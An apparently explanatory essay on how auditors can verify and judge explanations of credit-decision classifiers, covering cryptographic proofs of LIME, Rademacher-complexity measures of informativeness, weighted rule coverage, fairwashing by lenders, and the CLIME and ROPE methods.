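The tests used three datasets about income and credit, with 14 to 23 features. With standard LIME, the provider took at most a minute and a half to generate a proof, and the customer took 0.12 seconds to check it. With a variant called BorderLIME, the provider took nearly five minutes. BorderLIME explains the classifier at the nearest input it can find with the opposite decision, because far from the decision boundary, all the altered copies of the input may get the same decision, which leaves no differences for LIME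 to explain.

The proof lets a single customer check her own explanation, which no amount of sampling would let her do. She doesn't need other people's explanations, and the size of the region doesn't matter, because she checks the calculation itself rather than whether it agrees with other cases. But the proof shows only that the provider ran LIME correctly on the committed model. LIME's weighted sum may still fit the model badly, and she may learn little even from a faithful explanation.

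The models were also tiny, with two layers of 16 units in the neural networks and five or six trees in the random forests. LIME ran on only 300 altered copies of each input, and the proof has to cover the model's output on every one. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), generating a proof of this kind typically takes at least 1,000 times as much work as the calculation itself, and complete proofs for machine learning models still appear infeasible. *Beyond Training* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the largest models and found no product for such proofs at any of the four vendors it examined.

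*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) is more optimistic. It presents a proof system for DeepSeek-V3, a very large language model, and describes verifiable AI as "already within reach", though still computationally intensive. Even if verifying a single output is practical, a LIME explanation would need hundreds or thousands of outputs. For small credit models, the proofs in *ExpProof* are already fast enough for decisions that don't have to be instant.

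Interactive proofs may reduce the work an auditor has to do. In *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025) let an auditor with little computing power question a powerful but untrusted party about its results and accept them only if they are probably close to correct. They developed the method for estimates of how training examples influence a model's output. It might extend to feature attributions, because their mathematical result covers any weighted sum of yes/no inputs, and a LIME explanation of a text has that form.

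None of these proofs helps if the provider trained the committed model to make biased decisions and still produce innocent-looking explanations, which Yadav, Laufer and colleagues note is possible. *ExpProof* would certify those explanations because they are correct for that model. Preventing this would require the provider to also prove how it trained the model. *ZKBoost* (2026) describes such a proof for XGBoost, a widely used method for training boosted trees. The proof shows that the provider knows a dataset from which the standard training procedure produces the committed model, without revealing the dataset or the model.

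Another system, ZkAudit, lets auditors ask questions about the training data as well. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that the provider commits to its data and its model, then proves that training on the data produced the model. Auditors can then request calculations on both. In principle, these could include the coverage and precision of a set of rules on the committed data, with no sampling error. But the survey stresses that proving how a model was trained is substantially harder than proving what it outputs. The figures would also describe only the training data, so an auditor would still need a fresh sample to measure how the rules perform on today's applicants.

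## When true explanations tell an auditor little

A cryptographic proof or a large sample can show that an explanation is correct, but not that it is informative. Günther and colleagues give the extreme example of an explanation that only repeats the decision. "The classifier refused your loan because its output was 'refuse'" is specific to the applicant, depends on the classifier and is true, but she learns nothing new from it. Less trivial explanations can have the same problem to a lesser degree.

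### What an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues measure what an explanation adds by comparing two sets. The first contains every classifier that the auditor considers possible and that makes the observed decision. The second contains only those for which the explanation would also be correct. If the two sets are identical, the explanation hasn't ruled out any classifiers.

If an auditor knows only that the loan classifier uses four yes/no features, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible classifiers, because each of the 16 feature combinations can lead to approval or refusal. Half of them, 32,768, refuse Ana. The counterfactual "with low debt, she would have got the loan" fixes the decision for one more combination and leaves 16,384 classifiers. The rule "low income and high debt, therefore refusal", if it has no exceptions, instead fixes the decisions for three combinations besides Ana's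 and leaves 4,096.

Counting the classifiers that remain possible no longer works when features are numbers, because infinitely many remain with or without the explanation. An explanation can also rule out a few odd classifiers without telling the auditor anything useful. The gradient of a decision tree is an example. It measures how fast the score changes as each feature changes slightly, but a tree's score is constant within each leaf, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. A gradient of zero rules out only trees that switch decisions at exactly this applicant's values.

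Günther and colleagues therefore compare the sets by their Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how well a set of functions can fit pure noise. It works like this:

1. Draw n random inputs and give each a label σ of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin.
2. Find the function in the set that agrees best with these labels.
3. Record its average agreement, and repeat with new inputs and new coin tosses.

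In symbols, for a set F of functions with values between −1 and 1,

Rₙ(F) = average over draws of [ max over f in F of (1/n) · Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ].

The complexity is 1 for a set of functions that can fit any labels and 0 for a set with a single function, because one function agrees with coin-flip labels as often as it disagrees, on average. An explanation is "informative" if the set of functions consistent with it has a lower complexity than the original set.

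In the loan example with n = 1, if classifiers in the set disagree on the random input, one of them matches the coin and the score is 1. If they all agree, the score averages 0. The complexity is therefore the share of combinations on which they disagree, which is 15/16 if the auditor knows only Ana's decision, 14/16 with the counterfactual and 12/16 with the rule.

A rule with exceptions tells the auditor less. "Low income" leads to refusal in six of the eight combinations it matches, but the auditor doesn't know which two are the exceptions. The classifier could still approve or refuse any one of the other 15 combinations, so the complexity stays at 15/16. The rule makes a difference only when n is at least 3, because the classifier approves only two of the eight low-income combinations and so can't approve three different ones.

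### Why complex classifiers defeat most explanations

Numerical features allow far more exceptions. Suppose the rule is "income below 20,000", with a precision of 3/4. A classifier could approve three thousand particular low-income applicants by making an exception for a tiny range around each one's income and debt. The ranges can be small enough to barely change the rule's precision, and a slight adjustment elsewhere keeps it at exactly 3/4. A decision tree of unlimited depth can do this for any finite sample, so the rule doesn't lower the complexity for any n.

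Günther and colleagues prove results of this kind for several types of explanation:

| Explanation | Not informative if the classifier could be | Informative if the classifier is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, or any polynomial | A function whose gradient is limited and changes slowly, or a polynomial of limited degree with limited coefficients |
| SHAP | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
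| Anchor with exceptions | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | A tree of any depth |
| Counterfactual, any input with the opposite decision | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual, the closest such input | – | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

The gradient describes the score only very close to the input. One can always bend a smooth function slightly at that point to give it the reported gradient, without changing its value at any of the sampled inputs. An ordinary counterfactual gives the decision at one other point, and a random sample of numerical inputs will practically never include that exact point. The closest counterfactual reveals much more, because any closer input must get the same decision as the applicant. But Günther and colleagues note that practical methods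 only look for some nearby input with the opposite decision and can't guarantee that it is the closest.

The result for SHAP is more surprising, since SHAP averages the classifier's output over the whole population. But SHAP calculates Ana's numbers by combining her values with other people's, which means running the classifier on artificial applicants who have exactly her income or exactly her debt. If both quantities are continuous, practically no real applicant shares either value exactly, so a deep tree can treat the artificial applicants differently from everyone in the sample. The numbers also depend on the classifier's average output, but a deep tree can adjust that average in the gaps between the sampled inputs. The result holds even if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, provided that these functions can be trees of any depth. SHAP should work best in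 this case, because it correctly recovers each function's contribution.

An explanation can tell an auditor more if the auditor also knows that the classifier is simple, but the kind of simplicity needed depends on the explanation. For gradients, there must be a limit on how quickly the gradient can change as well as on how steep the score can be. Günther and colleagues give the example of a score that is almost exactly a weighted sum but has tiny, steep ripples. The gradient at any one point describes a ripple rather than the overall slope.

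A provider can also make an explanation more informative by adding a stronger claim to it. A rule without exceptions is informative for trees of any depth, as long as its coverage is above zero, because it settles the decision for a whole region. For a gradient, the provider can add a radius and a limit on how much the gradient changes within it. This "locally stable" gradient is informative for all differentiable functions that are not too steep. In both cases, the auditor needs a reason to believe the extra claim.

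### Do the results apply to trained models?

The negative results describe what an auditor can conclude if she knows only that the classifier belongs to an enormous class. They don't show that any trained model behaves so erratically. Nobody trains a tree of unlimited depth, and many credit models use yes/no features or amounts grouped into bands, so many applicants share the same values. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative for classifiers on a known grid of this kind, given a large enough sample. For example, the auditor can work out the classifier's average output from Ana's SHAP numbers, and therefore how many of the 16 combinations it refuses. Günther and colleagues also cite work that built accurate image classifiers with low curvature, the property that makes gradients informative.

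But an explanation counts as "informative" if it reduces the complexity at all, even by a tiny amount. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves. One has to fit the applicant's decision, so seven are free to fit other labels. A counterfactual takes up another, reducing the number of free leaves to six. At depth 20, it reduces the number from 1,048,575 to 1,048,574. Both counterfactuals are informative under the theorem. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet measure how much information an explanation carries or establish how simple a classifier must be in practice.

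An explanation can also count as uninformative under the definition even when it is useful in the everyday sense. With an anchor that has a precision of 95%, the auditor can predict the decision for a random matching applicant and be right 95% of the time, whatever the depth of the tree. The Rademacher complexity doesn't reflect this because, in principle, a deep tree could still give any decision on each applicant in a finite sample. So the result on anchors with exceptions means only that the auditor can't rule out any particular pattern of decisions on such a sample, not that the anchor is worthless.

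Several anchors together can reveal things that no single one does, contrary to Günther and colleagues' further claim that any number of individually uninformative explanations will be uninformative together. Two rules with exceptions apply to Ana: "low income", with a precision of 3/4, and "low income and no missed payment", with a precision of 1/2. The first matches eight combinations, and the classifier refuses six of them. The second matches four of those eight, and the classifier refuses two. The other four combinations must therefore account for the other four refusals, so the classifier refuses everyone with a low income and a missed payment. The same subtraction works with numerical features and deep trees if the auditor knows what share of applicants each rule matches.

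Experiments on trained models are a better guide to practice than worst-case classes, and they give some support to the pessimists. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models that verifiably relied on artefacts planted in the training data. They tested whether explanations, including attributions, would reveal this to someone who didn't know which artefact to look for, and doubted that they would. This test is harder than the one SP-LIME passed in simulation, where the simulated user recognised every planted feature on sight, and it is closer to an auditor's position. Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, find that LIME and SHAP-style attributions can't reliably detect which features matter locally, even with exact calculations and independent features.

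Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine current explanations of single decisions being suitable for audits or for high-risk uses under the EU's AI Act, unless the developer vouches that the classifier is simple or the explanation is stable. This view seems too strong for a credit model with a few dozen features and rules whose precision the auditor can check. It is more convincing for attributions from a large network, because the auditor has no reason to assume the network is simple and no region in which to test the attributions.

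### Only linear classifiers have unlimited coverage

Mullins (2019), in *Identifying the Most Explainable Classifier*, also connects explanations to simplicity, but uses geometry. Each input is a point in a space of numerical features. An explanation is a ball that contains the point, not necessarily at its centre, and whose inputs all get the same decision. The coverage at that point is the radius of the largest such ball, so it is a length rather than a share of inputs. It is infinite if such balls can be arbitrarily large.

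Mullins proves that a classifier with more than one class has infinite coverage at every point only if it is linear, meaning that a flat boundary separates two classes. The theorem allows exceptions on "negligible" sets, which have no volume. The boundary itself is one such exception, because any ball around a point on it contains both decisions.

It is easy to see why linear classifiers have this property. Starting from any point off the boundary, move the centre of the ball straight away from the boundary and let the ball grow just enough to keep the point inside. The ball never reaches the boundary, so it can grow forever. The converse takes three steps:

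1. If balls of unlimited size all contain the same point, together they fill at least a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Each class must therefore contain a half-space.
2. Half-spaces that don't overlap must have parallel boundaries and face away from each other. There is room for only two, so the classifier has only two classes.
3. Applying the first step at every point shows that each class is exactly a half-space. Any gap between the two would have to be negligible, so they share one flat boundary.

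A classifier that refuses a loan if income is below one threshold and debt is above another fails this test. If both features are measured in comparable units and an applicant is one unit past each threshold, any ball that contains her and no approved applicant has a radius of at most 2 + √2, or about 3.4 units, because it has to fit into the corner between the thresholds. Yet the rule "income below the first threshold and debt above the second" describes every refusal. Coverage is limited here only because Mullins requires explanations to be balls.

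Mullins points out that his measure also depends on the units, since expressing income in cents instead of euros changes which sets are balls. A large radius also doesn't mean the explanation applies to many people. A linear classifier that refuses one applicant in a thousand has infinite coverage everywhere in his sense, but no explanation of a refusal can apply to more than 0.1% of applicants. The theorem makes precise the intuition that linear classifiers are the easiest to explain, but an auditor can't use it to judge a set of rules.

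### Rules that are narrower than necessary

Even for a simple classifier, a provider can choose explanations that reveal little. The loan classifier refuses everyone with a missed payment. The provider could tell a refused 23-year-old that the reason was "missed payment and under 25". This rule has a precision of 1, but it matches only 4 of the 16 combinations, while "missed payment" matches 8. Adding her income and debt narrows the rule to a single combination. The provider would then need eight such rules to explain the refusals that "missed payment" explains alone, and an auditor would need more data to check them because each would match fewer cases.

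Providers have a commercial reason to give true explanations that reveal little. A competitor who collects enough decisions from a model can train a copy of it, and explanations make that easier. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) presents a method meant to protect lenders from copying without giving customers false explanations. The method applies to models that consist of rules, like the loan classifier. An explanation counts as faithful if it includes every condition of one of the model's rules that the applicant meets, and it may include other conditions she meets. If the model refuses everyone with an income below $5,000, then "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under" is a faithful explanation for a 19-year-old refused under that rule. Within a limit on length, the method looks for the faithful explanation that covers the fewest past applicants.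 Rudin's earlier method with Shaposhnik instead looked for rules that covered more past cases.

Zhong and colleagues defend the added conditions by noting that one can always split a rule in two without changing any decision. The loan classifier could list "missed payment and under 25" and "missed payment and 25 or over" as separate rules, and the first would then be the rule that actually applied. This is logically correct, but it would justify adding any feature. An auditor looking for age discrimination would get a false alarm, and the applicant might needlessly wait until she turns 25. A condition that makes no difference to the decision also doesn't seem to be one of the principal reasons that US lenders have to state. Zhong and colleagues would add a notice that there may be other reasons for the refusal, but that wouldn't tell the applicant that one of the stated conditions is irrelevant.

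They tested the method on three credit datasets, including the FICO data. A simulated competitor could submit 2,000 applications to each model and chose them in one of three ways. The results were as follows:

- The explanations covered fewer refusals in the test data than either the model's own rules or those rules with random conditions added. This was true for all three datasets and all three ways of choosing applications.
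- On the FICO and German credit data, the competitor's copies usually matched the original model less well than with the other two kinds of truthful explanation, even after 2,000 applications. The advantage was less clear on the third dataset. In some cases, the competitor did about as badly as with no explanations at all.
- None of the explanations applied to an approved case in the test data. LIME's explanations, converted into rules, wrongly predicted refusal for 19.78% of approved cases in the FICO data, 15.71% in the German data and 3.33% in the third dataset.
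- LIME was sometimes slightly better at protecting the model after the first 1,000 applications. Zhong and colleagues explain that a competitor can use a truthful rule directly for predictions, but not a false one.

Like this competitor, an auditor with query access submits applications, collects explanations and tries to work out how the model decides. Zhong and colleagues judge their success by how small a share of refusals the explanations cover. The auditor uses the same share to measure how much the explanations account for, but wants it to be high. Faithfulness and wide coverage therefore conflict whenever the provider wants to keep the model secret.

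Zhong and colleagues argue that without such protection, companies may keep using black boxes and unfaithful explanations. They add that a customer with a faithful explanation can check her data, appeal or consider legal action. This argument is reasonable for customers, who each want a correct reason for one decision, but it doesn't help an auditor who wants to understand all the decisions. A provider could give customers the narrow rules and give the auditor the wide ones in confidence.

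An auditor with query access can also expose unnecessary conditions by dropping them one at a time. For "missed payment and under 25", she submits applications with a missed payment from people of all ages. If the classifier refuses every one, the age condition is probably unnecessary. Abductive explanations pass this test by definition. For numerical conditions, the auditor also has to try moving each threshold. "Income below 5,000" is needlessly narrow if the classifier refuses everyone below 20,000, even though dropping the income condition would include applicants it accepts.

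### Coverage of the decisions that matter

A set of wide rules can also be of little use if it leaves out the decisions people want explained. Suppose an auditor looks at 900 approvals and 100 refusals, and the provider's rules explain 880 of the approvals and 10 of the refusals. The rules cover 89% of all decisions but only 10% of refusals, and the people who want an explanation are mostly refused applicants.

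One remedy is to report coverage separately for each class. Another is to give each refusal more weight. With a weight of 9, the 100 refusals count as much as the 900 approvals. The total weight is then 900 + 9 · 100 = 1,800. The rules explain 880 + 9 · 10 = 970 of that, so weighted coverage is 54%.

Weights can also guide the choice of rules. Suppose there is room for four rules. Three rules explain 500, 300 and 80 approvals, and ten others explain 10 refusals each, with no overlap. The best four depend on what the auditor wants to maximise:

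| Quantity maximised | Approvals explained | Refusals explained | Coverage of all decisions | Coverage of refusals | Coverage with weight 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | 880 | 10 | 89% | 10% | 53.9% |
| Number of decisions, with weight 9 for refusals | 800 | 20 | 82% | 20% | 54.4% |
| Coverage of the class that is covered less | 500 | 30 | 53% | 30% | 42.8% |

Even with equal weight for both classes, the chosen rules leave 80% of refusals unexplained. The refusals in this example have many different reasons, so each refusal rule explains few decisions.

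The greedy guarantee of 1 − 1/e still holds with fixed, nonnegative weights, because the total weight of the decisions that a rule newly explains can't grow as the set of rules gets larger. This can fail if a decision has negative weight. Explaining that decision reduces a rule's gain only if no other rule in the set already explains it, so the rule's gain can grow as rules are added.

However, the guarantee applies to the weighted total, not to each class. An auditor who wants to avoid covering any group badly might instead maximise the coverage of the worst-covered group. This measure isn't submodular, because a rule can add more to a larger set than to a smaller one. In the example, any first rule adds nothing to the measure because it leaves one class with no coverage. After a rule for approvals, a rule for refusals raises the lower coverage from zero to 10%.

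Greedy selection can fail badly when the goal is to maximize the lowest coverage across groups. Krause, McMahan and colleagues show this for sensor placement in *Selecting Observations against Adversarial Objectives*, which they extended in *Robust Submodular Observation Selection* (2008). In a version of their counterexample adapted to auditing, a bank has a northern and a southern branch, and an auditor can choose two rules to explain its refusals. One candidate rule explains all refusals in the north and none in the south, and another does the reverse. Two more candidates each explain a different 1% of the refusals at each branch. A greedy algorithm first picks one of these 1% rules, because it raises the lower coverage from zero to 1%, while either single-branch rule would leave the other branch at zero. It then picks the other 1% rule and finishes at 2%, although the two single-branch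 rules together would have reached 100%.

Krause and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result unless P = NP. Suppose each decision is its own group. The worst group's coverage is then 1 if the rules explain every decision and 0 otherwise. An algorithm that guaranteed even a billionth of the best result would therefore have to find rules that explain every decision whenever such rules existed, which would solve the set cover problem.

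The two classes of a yes/no classifier are an exception, because each rule applies to only one outcome and so can't explain decisions in both classes. The auditor can try every split of the four places between the classes, such as one rule for approvals and three for refusals, run greedy selection separately for each class, and keep the best split. Each class then gets at least 1 − 1/e of the coverage it could have with its number of rules, so the same guarantee holds for the lower of the two coverages. The difficulty arises with groupings such as branch, region or age, where the same rule can explain decisions in several groups.

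For these groups, Krause and colleagues offer the SATURATE algorithm, which can choose more rules. It sets one coverage target for all groups and counts each group's coverage only up to that target. The average of these capped values is submodular and reaches the target only when every group does, so the algorithm adds rules greedily until the average reaches the target. It then lowers the target if this took too many rules and raises it otherwise, repeating the process until it finds the highest target it can reach.

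The result is at least as good for the worst group as the best set of k rules, but it may contain up to αk rules. If the groups are of equal size and each rule explains at most 50 decisions, α is 1 + ln 50, or about 4.9, so when k is ten the result could contain 49 rules. Krause and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a substantially smaller set, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. In practice, they got good results without allowing any extra items. On rainfall data from 167 locations in the Pacific Northwest, SATURATE did far better than greedy selection on the worst location, and its average results were comparable to those of a greedy algorithm that optimised the average. These experiments were about sensors, so it is an open question whether protecting the worst group would reduce average performance as little when choosing rules.

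### Who should set the weights

The weights can determine which rules an auditor sees. In the example with four places, any weight below 8 for refusals produces one refusal rule, a weight between 8 and 30 produces two, and a weight between 30 and 50 produces three. Above 50, all four rules explain refusals and none explain approvals. A provider could therefore announce that each refusal counts seven times as much as an approval, which sounds generous, and still publish the same rules as it would without weights.

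*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes judging an explanation by how much it helps someone with a particular decision. By that standard, the auditor should set the weights, because she knows what she has to decide. An auditor investigating complaints about refused loans might give approvals no weight, while one who suspects a bank of lending recklessly would care more about approvals. The provider shouldn't choose the weights because it has an interest in the outcome, and it especially shouldn't choose them after seeing which ones make its rules look best.

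Setting weights in advance has a drawback too, because a provider that knows them can concentrate on the easiest decisions to explain in each class. The auditor can limit this by also asking for the unweighted number of decisions explained in each group. Anyone can then recalculate coverage with different weights, so regulators, consumer groups and the provider don't have to agree on a single set.

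Maximising the worst group's coverage avoids weights, but someone still has to define the groups. Treating all refusals as one group can hide that the rules explain none of the refusals at one branch. If the groups are very small, a single unusual decision can reduce the lowest coverage to zero. Coverage estimates are also less reliable for small groups. With 100 refusals in the sample, the margin of error for their coverage is about 14 percentage points, so the true coverage behind the 10% in the example could be over 20%. An auditor who wants a smaller margin has to draw many more decisions or sample refusals separately.

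## Why explanation methods can be gamed and what protects against it

Weights are only one of the settings a provider can choose to its own advantage. How much that matters depends on what the provider wants. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative contexts from adversarial ones. In a cooperative context, everyone has the same goal. Developers who debug their own model gain nothing from a misleading explanation, and a company that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer wants doctors to use it well. In an adversarial context, the goals conflict. A bank that refuses a loan knows that the applicant may use its explanation to argue that the decision was discriminatory, so it has little reason to reveal how its model works and a strong reason to give an explanation that is hard to contest.

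Bordt and colleagues discuss "post-hoc" explanations, which a separate method such as LIME or SHAP produces after the model has made its decision. Using such explanations to make a discriminatory model look fair is called "fairwashing". Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, regard fairwashing as a structural risk of all post-hoc explanations, not just an occasional abuse. They argue that observed data can't show whether a model's reasoning treats groups equally without causal assumptions. This is convincing for an auditor who has only records. An auditor who can query the model can test pairs of applications that differ only in sex, but that doesn't require explanations. Bordt and colleagues similarly argue that testing the decisions directly is usually better than testing the explanations.

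Fairwashing doesn't require a false statement. If a bank decides by ethnicity, and everyone within each postcode has the same ethnicity, a rule about postcodes can match every decision.

### Answers about applicants who don't exist

LIME, SHAP and anchors all run the classifier on artificial inputs, some of which could never occur. Suppose again that everyone under 25 has a low income, which rules out 4 of the 16 combinations in the loan example. A second bank makes the same decision as the first on all 12 possible combinations, but its classifier would refuse anyone under 25 with a higher income. That refusal could easily be an accident of training, since no such applicant appeared in the data.

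Ana's attributions still differ between the two banks. If SHAP treats all 16 combinations as equally likely, "under 25" gets exactly zero at the first bank and 1/12, or about +0.08, at the second. An auditor would see an age effect at the second bank, where age has never changed a decision and never could.

An explanation can also err the other way and hide an effect that real applicants experience. In *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models*, Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues describe earlier work in which a classifier decided real cases by a sensitive feature such as race, while LIME's explanations pointed to a harmless one. A provider can do this deliberately because the explanation depends on answers from the classifier that no real applicant will receive.

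The version of SHAP that averages only over people who share the fixed features avoids running the classifier on impossible applicants, but it can give a nonzero score to a feature the classifier ignores.

### What the provider can choose

Even when inputs are realistic, a provider has to make choices that neither the law nor the mathematics determines. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) studies explanations that highlight a few features and withhold the rest.

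One such choice is how to compare features measured in different units. Suppose an applicant would have got a loan with $8,000 more income or one more year in her job. A counterfactual method usually reports the smaller change, so it needs an exchange rate between dollars and years, which it normally bases on how widely each feature varies in the training data. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, a year is equivalent to $5,000 in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's. The first lender would count the extra income as 1.6 years and tell the applicant to stay in her job longer, while the second would count it as 0.8 years and tell her to earn more.

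US lenders have a similar choice when they state their principal reasons. The official interpretation of Regulation B suggests two methods. A lender can look for the features on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. These can give different answers, as in this invented example:

| | Points for income | Points for debt |
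|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 20 | 30 |
| Average of those who just passed | 35 | 40 |
| Average of all applicants | 38 | 50 |

A rejected loan applicant is 15 points short on income and 10 on debt compared with applicants who just passed, so income comes first. Compared with all applicants, she is 18 points short on income and 20 on debt, so debt comes first. The lender could list both if there were only two features, but with fifty features and room for four reasons, the comparison group can determine which reasons she is given. Regulation B forbids leaving out a principal reason but doesn't precisely define the term. The lender may also write just "length of residence", without mentioning that it was too short.

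A counterfactual usually gives the easiest change that would alter the outcome, while a principal reason is supposed to show what counted most against the applicant. Barocas and colleagues warn that a counterfactual might therefore conceal that a decision depended largely on race, because applicants can't change their race. They also point out that a lender can choose the counterfactual's target interest rate and may pick the most profitable one.

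For images, the equivalent choice is the baseline, the value that replaces a missing pixel. If the baseline is black, removing a dark pixel changes the image much less than removing a bright one. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) notes that explanations optimised for a test with a black baseline often omit important dark objects, such as a dark dog. In the paper's experiments, SHAP and another attribution method, both with a baseline of zero, scored much better when the test also replaced pixels with values near zero than when it used bright or random values. A provider that chooses both the explanation method and the test can therefore make the method look good.

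A quality score may not determine which explanation to use. For one customer in a bank's marketing data, Shrotri and colleagues produced two lists of the five most important features. The lists shared three features. The first also included the number of previous contacts with the bank and their outcome, while the second included the number of contacts in the current campaign and whether the customer had a personal loan. The two explanations matched the classifier on 91% and 90% of the sampled inputs, so a provider could defend either.

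Bordt and colleagues conclude that this ambiguity lets providers influence explanations in ways nobody can detect. The argument is strongest for attributions. When explanations are rules without exceptions, the provider can still choose which true rule to give, but a false rule has exceptions that an auditor with query access can look for.

### One explanation seen alone

An applicant normally receives only one explanation, and she may discover that it is selective only by comparing it with someone else's. The loan classifier has the same two separate reasons to refuse Ben and an older applicant who is otherwise like him. The bank could tell Ben "missed payment" and the older applicant "low income and high debt". Both explanations would be true, and neither applicant could tell that the bank was giving different reasons to different age groups.

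Applicants are unlikely to get these comparisons from the bank. Barocas and colleagues discuss proposals to give each person several explanations, or a tool for exploring changes, but argue that this would eventually reveal the model, which companies want to keep secret. A consumer group can collect explanations from many people instead, but it may need a large sample to find two comparable ones. An auditor with query access can create the comparison by submitting two applications that differ only in age.

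### Instability is not deception

Explanations can also change without any intent to mislead. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) distinguishes two such problems. An explanation method is unstable if small changes to the input substantially change the explanation. It lacks robustness to "distribution shift" if an explanation that fits one population stops fitting when the population changes. LIME can also give different explanations for the same application on different runs because it draws its altered copies at random.

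A changed explanation doesn't prove that the provider manipulated it. Sometimes the explanation should change. For example, SHAP rightly gives Ana's low income a different number if she also has a missed payment. Instability is a fault when the explanation changes but the classifier's behaviour around the input does not.

Stability isn't evidence of honesty either, because a provider can produce stable explanations by always using the same convenient baseline. But instability helps a dishonest provider, who can rerun a method until the result is convenient. *ExpProof* prevents this abuse because the provider can't choose the random numbers on its own.

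### Sampling only possible inputs

One way to keep impossible inputs from distorting explanations is to exclude them. CLIME, the method of Shrotri and colleagues, lets the user describe the allowed inputs with a logical formula. For the bank's marketing data, the formula requires that a customer has never been contacted if and only if the time since the last contact is undefined and its outcome is unknown. It also requires students to be unmarried and under 35. CLIME draws altered copies that satisfy the formula, each with almost equal probability, and then fits a weighted sum as LIME does.

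It also estimates how well the weighted sum fits. The true fidelity, ρ, is the share of all allowed inputs on which the explanation and the classifier give the same class. There are usually too many inputs to check, so CLIME samples enough of them for its estimate ρ̂ to satisfy

Pr[ (1 − ε)ρ ≤ ρ̂ ≤ (1 + ε)ρ ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where the user chooses the relative error ε and the risk δ. Before it does this, it runs a cheaper check for whether fidelity is below a minimum, and stops if so. Nobody needs to know whether a useless explanation has a fidelity of 5% or 1%. On 150 test problems, CLIME was 7.5 times faster on average than an existing method with the same kind of guarantee, and unlike that method, it needs only queries.

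Shrotri and colleagues explained 100 decisions of each of ten random forests trained on the marketing data. Average fidelity was 0.90 without constraints and 0.89 with them, so excluding impossible inputs did not improve the fit. Fidelity rose to 0.98 when they also restricted the inputs to customers the bank had never contacted before. Explanations of decisions about these customers often cited details of nonexistent previous contacts when generated without constraints, but never did with constraints. In the income data, fidelity for men without a college degree was only 0.68, but it rose to 0.98 among those with no information about capital gains or losses.

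Part of this improvement comes from each added constraint shrinking the region, so that the explanation applies to fewer people. Fidelity also gives every allowed input equal weight, however rare it is. Missed payments, for example, were five times rarer in the earlier loan file than among the 16 combinations. An explanation with a certified fidelity of 98% could therefore do much worse on the bank's actual customers.

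Constraining the inputs used to generate an explanation can help expose a classifier's hidden reliance on race. Shrotri and colleagues tested this on re-arrest data with a classifier built to conceal that reliance. LIME ranked an irrelevant feature first in all 200 explanations. When they allowed only inputs that differed in at most two yes/no features from each of three similar real cases, race came first in 60% of the explanations. When they allowed five or more differences, the irrelevant feature again came first almost every time. For an ordinary classifier, changing this limit had very little effect.

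An auditor with query access can therefore run CLIME at several distances and check whether the leading feature changes. A high fidelity score would not have revealed the deception, because the weighted sum can fit the artificial inputs well. Shrotri and colleagues accept that more sophisticated deceptions may be possible. The auditor should also write the constraints, or at least review them, since a provider could use them to exclude inconvenient cases.

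### Explanations that survive a change of population

Excluding unrealistic inputs doesn't help when two features always occur together. Suppose a classifier decides by income alone, and the people with low incomes are exactly those who live in one district. The explanation "lives in the district, therefore refusal" then has perfect fidelity until richer people move in.

ROPE, the method of Lakkaraju and colleagues, tries to prevent this by testing an explanation on altered inputs while it is still being fitted. It looks for the explanation E that minimises

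average over inputs x of [ max over δ in Δ of the error of E at x + δ ].

The error measures how much the explanation disagrees with the classifier, and Δ is the set of permitted changes, which limits both the total change and the change to any single feature. If this quantity is at most ε, then changing one feature within the limits changes the outputs of the explanation and the classifier by nearly the same amount, with an average difference of at most 2ε. The explanation based on districts would fail this test, because changing the district changes its output but not the classifier's.

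Lakkaraju and colleagues tested ROPE on a neural network and records of defendants, school students and patients. Each dataset came from two places, such as two states or two school districts. They fitted explanations on data from one place and tested them on the other. The figures are the shares of decisions on which the explanation agreed with the network, first in the original place and then in the new one:

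| Method | Defendants | Students | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| ROPE, one linear model | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.68 |
| ROPE, several sets of rules | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

MUSE, which uses only the original data, lost the most agreement with the network. ROPE with several sets of rules did best in both places. The single linear model lost nothing on the student data, but it agreed with the network on only 57% of decisions to begin with, so an auditor should ask for the initial agreement as well as the drop. ROPE was also more stable. After a little random noise was added to the data, its explanations were 18% to 21% more similar to the originals than those of the other methods.

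The protection covers only the permitted changes, which someone has to choose. For sets of rules, ROPE tries a random sample of these changes rather than finding the worst one. Its tests covered ordinary differences between places, not a provider trying to mislead an auditor.

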